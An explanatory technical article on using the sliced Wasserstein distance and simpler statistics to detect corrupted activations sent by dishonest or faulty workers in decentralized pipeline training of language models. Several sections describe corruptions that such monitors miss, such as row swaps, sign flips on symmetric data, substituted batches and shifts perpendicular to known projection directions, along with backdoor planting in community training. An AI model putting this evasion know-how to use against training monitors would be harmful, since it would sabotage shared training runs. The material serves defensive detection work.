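# Sliced Wasserstein distance for detecting drift and corruption in neural network activations

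## Hidden activations and how they can be corrupted

The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how much two collections of vectors differ. To compute it, one projects both collections onto many randomly chosen lines, finds how far the points of one must move along each line to match the points of the other, and averages the results. It suits vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates because comparing points along a single line takes little computation. One use is monitoring neural networks. A network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which passes intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, to the next. These numbers tend to follow a fairly stable pattern, so a departure from it can be a sign that a person or a fault has interfered with the computation.

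The best-documented security application involves language models that many separate owners train together over the internet on untrusted machines. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) uses sliced Wasserstein distance as one of four measures for detecting machines that send false activations.

### From a batch to a table of vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. Each layer then takes in one vector per token and outputs a new vector of the same width for each. In a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does this in two steps. Attention adds information from earlier tokens in the same text to each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both steps depend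 on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Models process many texts at once, as a batch. Stacking the vectors that a layer produces for one batch gives a table with one row per token. In the main experiments of Dolatabadi and colleagues, each machine handles 12 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the table has 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 rows. It has 1,024 columns, the width of the model, and so holds about 12.6 million numbers. The model has 16 layers and eight copies of it run in parallel, so a single training step produces 128 such tables.

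Each batch contains different text, so practically every entry in the table changes from one batch to the next, and comparing tables entry by entry would be useless. The overall shape of the data is much steadier. Texts in a batch are more or less random draws from a large corpus, and for a fixed set of weights θ a layer's output is a fixed function of the text. A random token in a random text therefore gives a random vector *h*(*x*; θ), which has a probability distribution. The table is a sample from this distribution, a cloud of 12,288 points in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Another batch gives different points, but they should lie in roughly the same region and have roughly the same spread.

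Activation rows from the same text share a subject and a style, and attention has mixed information between them, so 12,288 rows from 12 texts carry less information than 12,288 independent draws would. Two uncorrupted batches can therefore differ by more than a formula for independent samples predicts.

### Drift and corruption

Drift is a change in the distribution of activations relative to a reference, which is a stored set of activations, or a summary of them, that represents normal behaviour. Much drift is harmless. It can come from new data, such as when the corpus moves from news articles to computer code, or from training, because every step changes the weights and therefore the function that turns text into activations. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its hardware fault detector on a sliding window of recent values instead of a fixed reference, because normal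 differences between machines can change with the data and as training progresses.

An activation is corrupted if it differs from the value the layer would have computed correctly, whatever the distribution looks like. Corruption and drift in the distribution often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A machine that returns the activations of a different but equally ordinary batch has corrupted every row, yet the distribution is almost unchanged. A model halfway through training may have drifted far from its early activations without any corruption.

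Dishonest machine owners are one source of corruption. They may want to wreck the training run, or they may want the reward for taking part without paying for the computation. The cheapest way to avoid the computation is to send a table of zeros or random numbers.

Hardware can accidentally cause similar damage. When a chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, this is called silent data corruption. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a latent defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long stress. Few of the computed values are wrong, but some of those are wrong by large factors. This can happen because of how numbers are stored. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, flipping a single exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by at least 2, and for higher bits by 256, 65,536 or far more.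 Xia and colleagues cite an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such faults could affect training at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks.

To find out which faults matter, Xia and colleagues flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 activation values at 1% of training steps in two small language models. Faults in most parts of a layer sharply raised the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), but later clean steps repaired most of the damage. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which tokens attention draws on, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest error at the end of training. Later operations in the same layer damp these faults so strongly that a monitor of the loss, or of the size of the activations, can miss them. The experiment did not include a distance between distributions, but any check on a layer's final output has the same weak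 signal.

Corruption can also start with the input. Someone may alter the text or image to make the network misbehave, as with adversarial inputs and backdoor triggers. The machines still do their arithmetic correctly, so the activations are wrong only compared with those the unaltered input would have produced. Repeating the computation cannot reveal this because it returns the same numbers.

### Why corruption spreads in pipeline training

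A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the batch goes through all the layers, and the final output gives the loss. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which indicate how the loss would change if each weight changed. Finally, an update uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The two common ways of dividing this work among machines differ a great deal in what a dishonest machine can do.

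In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own batch. The machines exchange only their weight gradients, which they average before the update. Their gradients all estimate the same quantity, so a defender can compare them and discard or down-weight those that lie far from the rest. Much research on "Byzantine" faults, which are arbitrary and possibly hostile, has refined this idea.

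Pipeline parallelism splits the model into stages of consecutive layers, which are held on different devices (*Go With The Flow*, 2025). A worker, the machine that computes one stage, receives activations from the previous stage and sends its own to the next. In the backward pass, it receives and sends activation gradients, which measure how the loss would change if the activations changed. Volunteers can therefore take part without a machine large enough for the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls decentralized training of this kind "now well established" and cites a public run. Large runs usually combine pipeline parallelism with data parallelism. In the main SENTINEL experiments, 128 workers form a grid of 16 stages with eight replicas each, and the replicas of a stage share the same weights.

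The trouble is that the stages form a chain. With *p* stages the output is

*y* = *f*ₚ(… *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)) …),

and each function takes whatever the previous one delivers. Suppose a worker at stage 3 of 16 sends false activations. Stages 4 to 16 then do correct arithmetic on wrong numbers, and the loss at the end belongs to an output that the model never honestly produced. The backward pass starts from that loss, so the gradients are wrong at all 16 stages, including stages 1 and 2, which had finished their forward work before anything went wrong. Averaging across the replicas then carries part of the error into the shared weights. A false activation gradient has a shorter reach, since it travels only backwards and harms only the stages before it. Dolatabadi and colleagues add that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, which leaves an attacker more room for large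 changes.

Honest workers further down the pipeline cannot easily detect corrupted activations. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stage that receives only zeros. With a single pipeline, the stage has no other values to compare them with, so it can only continue. Extra pipelines supply more values, but Lu and colleagues argue that activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, which makes defences based on averages less accurate. Errors can also grow from stage to stage, so the first worker to send noticeably abnormal values may be an honest one several stages after the worker that introduced the error.

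Lu and colleagues measured the damage by fine-tuning existing language models while an attacker flipped the sign of one stage's activations. They report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, perplexity on web text was 41 without an attack and 3,578 when the attack hit 70% of the iterations. Results at 30% were erratic. OPT-350M scored 38, slightly better than the clean model, while GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters went from 53 to 989. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had switched off dropout, the random zeroing of activations that normally guards against it. The clean models were therefore a poor baseline, and small differences from them mean little, but the more than eightyfold increase for OPT-350M is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

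### Computing everything twice

The obvious way to check a worker is to repeat its work. Lu and colleagues built a scheme in which each stage also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers. Each worker sends both its input and its output to the next worker, which runs the copied layers on that input and raises an alert if the result differs from the output it received. An attacker could pass this test by inventing an input and sending the correct output for it. To prevent that, every stage also sends its output directly to the stage after next, which can then check whether the claimed input was the real one. After an alert, a trusted central server relays the traffic, narrows the suspects down to two neighbouring stages and routes the data around them.

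The published version, *Position* (2024), describes this as a "100% detection strategy". In the preprint's experiments with sign flips in half of the iterations, the scheme reduced the perplexity of OPT-350M on web text from 3,564 to 35. That is again below the clean model's 41, and Lu and colleagues suggest that skipping stages happened to reduce overfitting. The scheme also requires the original and the copy to agree when neither is corrupted, so dropout had to be removed because it would have made them differ at random.

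Duplicating the work takes extra computation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge extra memory use and slower training, but the preprint gives no throughput figure. Dolatabadi and colleagues give one for the simplest arrangement, in which 160 of 320 workers only repeat the work of the other 160. They put its throughput at 6,483 tokens per second, compared with 12,966 for SENTINEL. They call the comparison conceptual, and the first number is exactly half the second, so the comparison is better read as a calculation than as a measurement. Still, losing about half the throughput is hard to avoid if every layer has to run twice on the same pool of machines.

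What the duplicated work buys is accuracy, which this literature reports in three numbers. Precision is the share of flagged workers that really are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious workers that get flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only when both are high. In the same comparison, duplication scores 100% on all three. SENTINEL, facing a mixture of attacks, has a precision of 91.9%, a recall of 87.2% and an F1 of 89.5%. The experiment had three malicious workers in each of 13 stages, 39 in all, and the percentages fit a count of 34 caught, five missed and three honest workers wrongly flagged.

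Xia and colleagues use less compute than full recomputation by repeating only the query and key computations, where faults do lasting damage and are hard to see, and lightly monitoring the rest of the forward pass. Together with a further protection for gradients, this slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%. Recomputation can detect transient hardware faults because they are unlikely to affect two runs in the same way. It does not protect against a dishonest owner, who controls both runs and can report any result.

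One can also check a sample of the work. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, call recomputing every step "a prohibitive overhead" and verify about 10% of steps. They consider an attacker who needs many malicious steps to plant a backdoor, because honest steps in between erase it, so the defender has time to catch the attack. The defender may not have that time if the attacker wants to break the run outright. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks on activations do their damage within a few iterations, possibly before the malicious worker is checked.

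That leaves a need for a check that takes little enough computation to run on every table passed between stages. A statistical check can do this because it doesn't need the correct values. A verifier, a trusted machine placed between the stages, keeps a reference for each stage and measures how far each new table is from it, without running any of the model's layers. This tests whether the activations look like the usual ones, but it can't determine whether the worker computed the right numbers for this batch.

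## How the sliced Wasserstein distance is computed

A verifier has to compare a new table with the reference as whole point clouds, not row by row. The Wasserstein distance does this, but it takes far too long to compute for tables of this size. Slicing makes the problem easier by projecting the points onto many lines and comparing the two tables along each line.

### Moving one cloud onto another

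Suppose tables *A* and *B* have *n* rows each. Pair every row of *A* with a different row of *B* and measure how far each row of *A* would have to travel to reach its partner. The Wasserstein distance is the average length of these journeys under the best possible pairing:

*W*₁(*A*, *B*) = min over σ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*a*(*i*) − *b*(σ(*i*))‖

Here σ pairs row *i* of *A* with row σ(*i*) of *B*, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Gaspard Monge posed a problem of this kind in 1781, about moving earth. In the 20th century, Leonid Kantorovich generalized it by letting each point split its mass among several destinations, which also covers tables with different numbers of rows.

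The subscript in *W*₁ is the value of *p* in a family of distances, *W*ₚ. To compute *W*ₚ, one raises each transport distance to the power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root, so a larger *p* gives long distances more weight. Dolatabadi and colleagues use *p* = 1, as do the calculations below unless otherwise noted. Much of the mathematical literature uses *p* = 2, and the two sets of values are not interchangeable.

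The distance is in the same units as the activations. It keeps growing as two sets of activations move apart, even when they no longer overlap, so it indicates how large a change is as well as whether one occurred.

Finding the best pairing takes a lot of computation. According to *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025), traditional exact methods take time on the order of *n*³ log *n*. A SENTINEL table has 12,288 rows, so *n*³ alone is about 1.9 trillion, and there are 151 million pairwise distances to consider. The Sinkhorn algorithm, an approximate method, reduces the time to the order of *n*² for a given precision.

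The second problem is statistical, so a faster algorithm would not solve it. The verifier has only samples from the two distributions, and in *d* dimensions the resulting error can shrink as slowly as *n*^(−1/*d*), where *n* is the number of rows sampled. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^*d* times as many rows. This factor is 1,024 in 10 dimensions and about 1.8 × 10^308 in 1,024 dimensions.

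Deshpande, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distance and its use for GANs*, trace this to sparsity, because in many dimensions even two samples from the same ball lie far apart. This can badly obscure a real change. If all 1,024 coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 1, two random points are about 45.3 apart, and even the nearest of 12,288 points in the other table is typically more than 40 away. The Wasserstein distance between two clean tables is therefore above 40, although the true distance between their distributions is zero. Moving one table by 10 units raises the typical distance between points only to 46.3. Real activations have correlated coordinates and so behave as if they had fewer dimensions, but they present the same kind of difficulty.

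### On a line, sorting is enough

Both problems are much milder in one dimension. Take two numbers *x*₁ < *x*₂ from one sample and *y*₁ < *y*₂ from the other. Pairing them in order gives a total distance of |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂|. The crossed pairing gives |*x*₁ − *y*₂| + |*x*₂ − *y*₁|, which is never less. Any pairing that is out of order contains at least one such crossing, and undoing the crossings one by one never raises the total. This leaves the smallest number paired with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. For *p* = 1, this pairing has the smallest possible total, though other pairings may tie with it.

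The Wasserstein distance on a line is therefore the average gap between the two sorted lists:

*W*₁ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*x*₍ᵢ₎ − *y*₍ᵢ₎|

where *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest value in the first sample. For the samples {5, 0, 3} and {4, 9, 1}, the sorted lists are 0, 3, 5 and 1, 4, 9. The gaps are 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is 2. If the samples differ in size, one compares their quantiles instead: the median with the median, the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile, and likewise for every level between 0 and 1. After sorting, this takes a single pass through both lists.

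Sorting *n* numbers takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, or about 167,000 for 12,288 numbers. An accurate estimate also needs far fewer samples on a line than in many dimensions. If extreme values are not too common, the error of *W*₁ on a line falls at least as fast as 1/√*n*, so four times as many rows halve it.

### From one line to many

To use this in 1,024 dimensions, one first turns each activation vector *x* into a single number by taking its dot product θ·*x* with a unit direction θ. This projection is the position of the point's shadow on a line in direction θ. A single shadow loses most of the information about the cloud, so the sliced Wasserstein distance averages over all directions:

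*SW*₁(*A*, *B*) = average over all unit directions θ of *W*₁(θ·*A*, θ·*B*)

where θ·*A* stands for the list of projected rows of *A*. There is generally no closed formula for this average, because the sorted order of the points changes with the direction, as Sisouk, Delon and Tierny explain in *A User's Guide to Sampling Strategies for Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025). In practice one estimates it from a finite number *L* of random directions:

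1. Draw *d* independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. Repeat this *L* times to get *L* directions.
2. Multiply both tables by these directions, which gives *L* projected lists of *n* numbers for each table.
3. Sort every list.
4. For each direction, average the absolute gaps between the two sorted lists.
5. Average the *L* results.

The first step uses normally distributed numbers because a vector with independent normal coordinates is equally likely to point in any direction. Drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 would fill a cube, and too many of the directions would point towards its corners.

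The total time is of the order *L*(*nd* + *n* log *n*), where the first term is for projecting and the second for sorting. With 50 directions, projecting one table of 12,288 rows and 1,024 columns takes about 629 million multiplications, and sorting the projections takes about 8 million steps. Most of the work is therefore projection, a single matrix multiplication, which ordinary hardware does well. A standard Transformer layer of the same width has about 12*d*² weights, or 12.6 million, and needs at least 155 billion multiplications for the same table. Projection needs about 0.4% as many, and the percentage is lower if a stage contains several layers.

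A verifier can also save storage by using the same directions throughout, since it then needs to keep only the sorted projections of the reference, which are 614,400 numbers instead of 12.6 million. However, an attacker who learns the directions can alter the activations in ways that don't affect the projections.

The sliced distance also avoids the full distance's slower statistical convergence. *Statistical optimal transport* shows that, for distributions inside a ball of radius 1, the error in estimating the sliced distance shrinks at the one-dimensional rate in any dimension as the sample grows. Tran and Schreuder (2025) build a statistical test on the sliced distance in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*.

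The method comes from computer graphics. A 2007 algorithm moved one cloud of points towards another by matching them along successive sets of perpendicular lines. *Wasserstein Barycenter and its Application to Texture Mixing* (Rabin, Peyré and colleagues, 2010) blends several image textures by computing a kind of average of their distributions. To make this practical, it replaces the full Wasserstein distance with a sum of distances between one-dimensional projections. *Sliced and Radon Wasserstein Barycenters of Measures* (Bonneel, Rabin and colleagues, 2014) develops two ways of computing such averages and applies them to texture mixing and to transferring colours between images.

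### An example with four points

Two small tables in the plane show the whole calculation:

*A* = (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1)

*B* = (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1)

The points of *A* are at the four corners of a square, and those of *B* are in pairs at two opposite corners. Both tables have mean (0, 0), and each coordinate is 1 for half of the points and −1 for the other half, so comparing the columns one at a time would find no difference. The table below gives the projections onto the two axes and the two diagonals.

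| Direction | *A*, projected and sorted | *B*, projected and sorted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | −1.414, 0, 0, 1.414 | −1.414, −1.414, 1.414, 1.414 | 0.707 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | −1.414, 0, 0, 1.414 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.707 |

The average over the four directions is 0.354. *A* and *B* differ in how their two coordinates occur together, and this difference can show up only along directions that mix the coordinates, as a random direction almost always does.

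In this example, the average over all directions can also be computed exactly. For a direction at angle φ to the horizontal axis, the one-dimensional distance is the smaller of |cos φ| and |sin φ|. Its average over the circle is (4/π)(1 − 1/√2), or about 0.373, so the estimate from four directions is within about 5% of the exact value.

The unsliced Wasserstein distance is 1, because two of the four points can stay where they are and the other two must each move 2 units. The sliced distance is never larger than the unsliced one, since a projection can shorten the distance between two points but cannot lengthen it. With *p* = 2, the same four directions would give a sliced distance of 0.707 instead of 0.354.

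### How large a shift appears

The simplest change is a shift, which adds the same vector *v* to every row. Each row's projection onto θ then moves by θ·*v*. The sorted order stays the same and the gaps between matched values are all equal, so the one-dimensional distance is exactly |θ·*v*|, whatever the shape of the cloud.

To average |θ·*v*| over directions, recall that θ is a vector *g* of *d* standard normal numbers divided by its length. By symmetry one may turn the axes so that *v* points along the first, which gives |θ·*v*| = ‖*v*‖ |*g*₁| / ‖*g*‖. The average of |*g*₁| is √(2/π), about 0.80, and for large *d* the length ‖*g*‖ is very close to √*d*. Hence

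*SW*₁ ≈ ‖*v*‖ √(2/(π*d*))

*High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact in a more general setting, where √*d* times the projected shift tends to a normal variable whose standard deviation is the length of the shift.

At *d* = 1,024 the factor is about 0.025, so a shift of length 10, such as adding about 0.31 to every coordinate, gives a sliced distance of about 0.25. With *p* = 2 the distance would be ‖*v*‖/√*d*, or about 0.31. Each projection also shrinks the cloud, so 0.25 is less negligible than it may look beside a shift of 10. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, a typical row has length 32, while its projection has a standard deviation of only 1.

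The formula also shows that the sliced distance only partly avoids the problems of high dimension. The sampling error on each line does not grow with *d*, but the distance produced by a shift of fixed length shrinks as 1/√*d*. If each coordinate keeps the same variance, the number of rows must therefore grow in proportion to *d* to keep the shift equally detectable, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

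Random directions differ greatly in how much of a shift they capture. At *d* = 1,024, only about one direction in 700 captures more than a tenth of it. Tran, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices*, conclude that the number of slices has to grow exponentially with the dimension because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift. That many slices are needed to find a direction close to *v*, but far fewer are enough to estimate the average over all directions. For a pure shift in many dimensions, the standard deviation of |θ·*v*| is about 76% of its mean, whatever the dimension, so 50 directions give an error of about 11%. The error falls as 1/√*L*, so reducing it to 1% takes about 5,700 directions.

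### What a distance of zero means

The distance averaged over all directions is zero only if the two distributions are equal. One-dimensional distances are never negative, so if their average is zero, the projections agree in almost every direction. The rest of the proof, which Nguyen gives in full, uses the characteristic function. This function is the average of exp(*i* ω·*x*) over the distribution for each vector ω, and it determines the distribution.

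Any vector ω can be written as *t*θ, where *t* is a number and θ is a unit vector, so ω·*x* equals *t*(θ·*x*). The characteristic function at ω thus depends on the distribution only through its projection onto θ. If two distributions have the same projections in almost every direction, their characteristic functions agree almost everywhere, and because these functions are continuous, they agree everywhere. A distribution's projections onto all lines therefore determine it, a result known as the Cramér–Wold theorem.

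A small sliced distance is much weaker evidence that two clouds match than a distance of zero. For clouds confined to a ball, the sliced distance gives an upper bound on the full Wasserstein distance, but for *p* = 1 this bound is proportional to *SW*₁^(1/(*d*+1)). In *d* = 1,024 dimensions, making the sliced distance a million times smaller lowers the bound by only 1.3%.

Tanguy, Flamary and Delon (2023), in *Reconstructing discrete measures from projections. Consequences on the empirical Sliced Wasserstein Distance*, note that for any fixed, finite set of directions, there are two different distributions whose computed distance is zero. Such pairs are easy to construct when there are fewer directions than dimensions. For example, fifty directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions leave at least 974 dimensions perpendicular to all of them, and shifting a table by any amount within those dimensions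 changes none of its projections.

With exactly as many directions as dimensions, the projections detect any shift, but different arrangements of points can still have the same projections. This happened in the four-point example, where the projections onto the two axes allow points at all four corners of the square but do not determine how much of the cloud sits at each corner.

Tanguy and colleagues prove that if one first fixes a finite set of points and then draws more than *d* random directions, with probability 1 no other distribution has the same projections in those directions. Each point of such a distribution would have to share a projection with one of the original points in every direction, which gives at least *d* + 1 linear equations for its *d* coordinates. The first *d* equations determine the point. If it is not one of the original points, it can satisfy the next equation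 only if the next random direction is perpendicular to a particular nonzero vector, which has probability zero. The distribution's points must therefore be among the original ones, and a single projection then determines their weights.

The guarantee is for directions drawn after the points are fixed, and it can fail if someone chooses the points to suit the directions. For example, the two triangles formed by alternate corners of a regular hexagon share no corner, but their corners project to the same points on each of three lines. An attacker who knows a verifier's directions could exploit such coincidences. Drawing fresh directions for each check would prevent this, but the verifier would have to keep the full reference, or a sample of its rows, and project it again each time.

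The threshold of 1,025 directions at a width of 1,024 has little practical significance for a detector, because two batches of different text never give a distance of exactly zero. Tanguy and colleagues also warn that a value near zero may be too weak to show closeness, even with more than *d* directions. They note that their result doesn't account for the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions in which the data effectively vary. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a measure for evaluating generative models, finds that the number of directions needed for a stable estimate of the squared distance between sets of image embeddings grows linearly with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the full width. Since the intrinsic dimension is rarely known, a practical alternative is to increase the number of directions, *L*, until the distance stabilizes.

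### Spreading the directions out

Independent random directions cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. Sisouk and colleagues compared several ways of spacing them more evenly, using clouds of 1,000 points drawn from normal distributions and between 100 and 10,100 directions. Up to five dimensions, evenly spread point sets converged fastest. At 20 and 50 dimensions, orthonormal sampling, which draws sets of mutually perpendicular unit directions at random, worked best. They recommend it above 20 dimensions, although it lacks a proven rate of convergence.

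*Repulsive Monte Carlo on the sphere for the sliced Wasserstein distance* (2025) reports a similar pattern for methods that keep directions apart. No method was best in every case, but orthonormal directions seemed to have an advantage in higher dimensions.

Orthonormal sampling helps most when *L* is at least comparable to *d*. For example, if the activations only shift by a vector *v* and *p* = 2, the squared distance along each direction is the squared component of *v*. By Pythagoras' theorem, these squares add up to ‖*v*‖² over *d* perpendicular directions, so a complete set gives the exact average. With 50 directions in a 1,024-dimensional space, the variance is only 5% lower than with independent random directions, because those are already almost perpendicular.

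Sisouk and colleagues also ran a test closer to the width of a language model. They grouped 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into 30 clouds of 200 images each and tried to recover the ten digits from the sliced distances between clouds. With one of their two layout methods, independent random directions and orthonormal directions both scored a perfect 1, while directions from the Halton sequence, a standard evenly spread set, scored 0.91. This test measures whether the distances rank the clouds usefully, which is closer to a detector's task than estimating an exact value.

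### Looking for the most revealing direction

The max-sliced Wasserstein distance is the distance along the direction in which the two clouds differ most, rather than an average over directions. Deshpande and colleagues introduced it for training GANs, networks that learn to generate images. For a shift *v*, the clouds differ most along *v*, so the result is the full length ‖*v*‖. The shift of length 10 gives 10 instead of 0.25. In the four-point example, the maximum is 0.707, along either diagonal.

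The max-sliced distance is harder to compute because each candidate direction requires sorting the projected points again, and there is no easy general way to find the true maximum. Deshpande and colleagues approximated it with a direction learned by the part of the GAN that tells real images from generated ones. Searching for the maximum can also pick out chance differences between clean batches. If rows were independent with variance 1 in each coordinate, the means of two clean tables of SENTINEL's size would lie about 0.41 apart, and the max-sliced distance would be at least that large.

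Other variants keep an average but give more weight to informative slices. Some learn a distribution that favors directions along which the clouds differ, while others weight each direction by the distance found along it. Another draws directions close to the line between a random point of one cloud and a random point of the other. According to Tran and colleagues, the methods that optimize take more computation, the faster ones are no longer true distances in the mathematical sense, and several become numerically unstable without careful tuning.

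They propose keeping the ordinary sliced distance and multiplying it by a constant. Suppose both clouds lie in the same subspace of *k* dimensions. Only the part of a random direction inside this subspace affects the projections. That part points in a random direction within the subspace, and its length, typically about √(*k*/*d*), scales all the gaps equally. The sliced distance in the full space is therefore a fixed multiple of the sliced distance in the subspace. For *k* = 50 and *d* = 1,024, the multiple is about 0.22. In their experiments on image generation and colour transfer, the ordinary distance was competitive with the more elaborate variants once they tuned the learning rate, which absorbs the constant.

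A constant factor in the distance doesn't affect a detector whose threshold is set from clean values of the same distance, because the threshold scales by the same factor. The assumption of a shared subspace is more doubtful for a detector, since corrupted activations may not lie in the same subspace as clean ones. Directions drawn uniformly from the whole space can pick up changes outside the clean subspace, which directions confined to it would miss.

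## What the distance sees and misses beside simpler statistics

The sliced Wasserstein distance is one of many ways to compare two tables of activations, and some others need less computation. Dolatabadi and colleagues use three simpler measures alongside it in SENTINEL, and other drift detectors rely on older statistical tests. No measure responds to every kind of corruption. Reversing every sign in a table can leave the sliced distance at zero. Doubling every activation makes the distance large but changes no signs.

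### Comparing tables entry by entry

SENTINEL's three simpler measures compare each entry of a new table *A* with the entry in the same position of a reference table *R*. Both tables have *n* rows and *d* columns. The mean absolute difference is

*L*₁ = (1/*nd*) Σ |*a*ᵢⱼ − *r*ᵢⱼ|

The second measure, which Dolatabadi and colleagues call normalized Euclidean distance, z-scores each table by subtracting the table's mean from every entry and dividing by the table's standard deviation. It then averages the squared differences between the z-scored tables. Each column can also be z-scored separately, but the calculations below z-score each table as a whole.

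The third measure is the sign flip ratio, the share of positions where the two tables' entries have opposite signs. It doesn't depend on the size of the entries.

All three depend on which row holds which token, but a verifier doesn't have the correct table for the text in the current batch. SENTINEL's reference is a running average of earlier tables, so an entry-by-entry comparison mostly tests whether each coordinate stays near its usual mean.

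### Comparing whole distributions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares two lists of numbers using their cumulative distributions, the curves that give the share of values at or below each level. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The one-dimensional Wasserstein distance *W*₁ is the area between the same curves. Once the ranges of the two lists no longer overlap, *W*₁ keeps growing as they move further apart, but the KS statistic stays at 1.

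A detector can compute a KS statistic for each of the 1,024 activation columns, then average them or take the largest. Taking the largest requires a stricter threshold because any of the 1,024 tests could raise a false alarm. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests.

The Fréchet distance *F* summarizes each table by its mean vector μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair:

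*F*² = ‖μ_A − μ_R‖² + tr(Σ_A + Σ_R − 2(Σ_A Σ_R)^(1/2))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *F* is the exact Wasserstein distance, with *p* = 2, between two normal distributions that have these means and covariances. Two tables with the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero, even if they differ in other ways.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that gives the similarity of two points. The common Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

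MMD² = average *k* within *A* + average *k* within *R* − 2 × average *k* between *A* and *R*

If the tables follow the same distribution, points in different tables are on average as similar as points in the same table, and the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal.

MMD depends heavily on its kernel's bandwidth σ. Two points with 1,024 independent coordinates are typically about 45 apart. With σ = 1, their similarity is about e^(−1,024), which a computer rounds to zero. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy of setting σ to the median distance between points, but still finds MMD highly sensitive to the choice of kernel.

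MMD also takes a lot of computation, because it compares every row with every other row. For two tables of SENTINEL's size, comparing the rows of one table with the rows of the other alone takes 155 billion multiplications, about as many as rerunning a Transformer layer. A standard approximation, random Fourier features, replaces the kernel with averages of cosines of random projections. With 200 features, it takes about 2.5 billion multiplications.

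*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) traces a chain of mathematical connections from the KS test through the Wasserstein distance to MMD. These closely related statistics still behave very differently when an attacker or a fault changes a table.

### One change at a time

The numbers below are original calculations from the definitions unless a source is named. The calculations compare a table of independent normal entries (mean 0, variance 1) with an altered copy of itself, so the alteration is the only difference. "Chance" means the difference between two clean tables of 12,288 independent rows, which is about 0.016 for the sliced distance.

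**Rescaling.** Multiplying every activation by a positive number α keeps the projected points in the same order and stretches each one, so

*SW*₁ = |α − 1| × average |θ·*x*|

For the idealized table, the projections have an average absolute value of √(2/π), or 0.80, so doubling every activation gives a distance of 0.80 and a 10% increase gives 0.08. The z-scored distance and the sign flip ratio are zero in both cases, because z-scoring removes the scaling factor α and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change signs.

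A large sliced distance doesn't necessarily mean large damage. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, point out that each layer in the usual Transformer design normalizes its input, so its output depends far more on the direction of an activation vector than on its length. However, the unnormalized vector also continues past the layer, and later layers add their outputs to it.

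Negating every activation leaves the distribution unchanged if it is symmetric about zero, so the sliced distance, the KS statistics, the Fréchet distance and MMD are all zero. If the distribution is symmetric about some other mean μ, negation shifts the distribution by a distance of 2‖μ‖. In 1,024 dimensions, the sliced distance is then about 0.05‖μ‖.

When a negated table is compared with the original, every sign has flipped and the z-scored distance is 4. This advantage largely disappears when the reference is an average of earlier tables. If a coordinate's mean is half a standard deviation above zero, an honest worker's entries differ in sign from that mean 31% of the time, and negation raises this to 69%. If the mean is zero, the rate is 50% with or without negation. With such a reference, the sign flip ratio, like the sliced distance, therefore needs nonzero means to detect negation.

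Swapping the rows of a table gives each token another token's activations, which ruins the computation. The sliced distance stays at exactly zero because sorting discards the row order. The other measures of distribution don't depend on the order either. Substituting activations from another ordinary batch raises the distance only by the usual chance difference between batches.

Half of the signs differ from those in the original table, and the mean absolute difference is 1.13, but two uncorrupted tables for different texts give the same values. An averaged reference helps only if some positions in a text have their own typical activations, as the first token often does.

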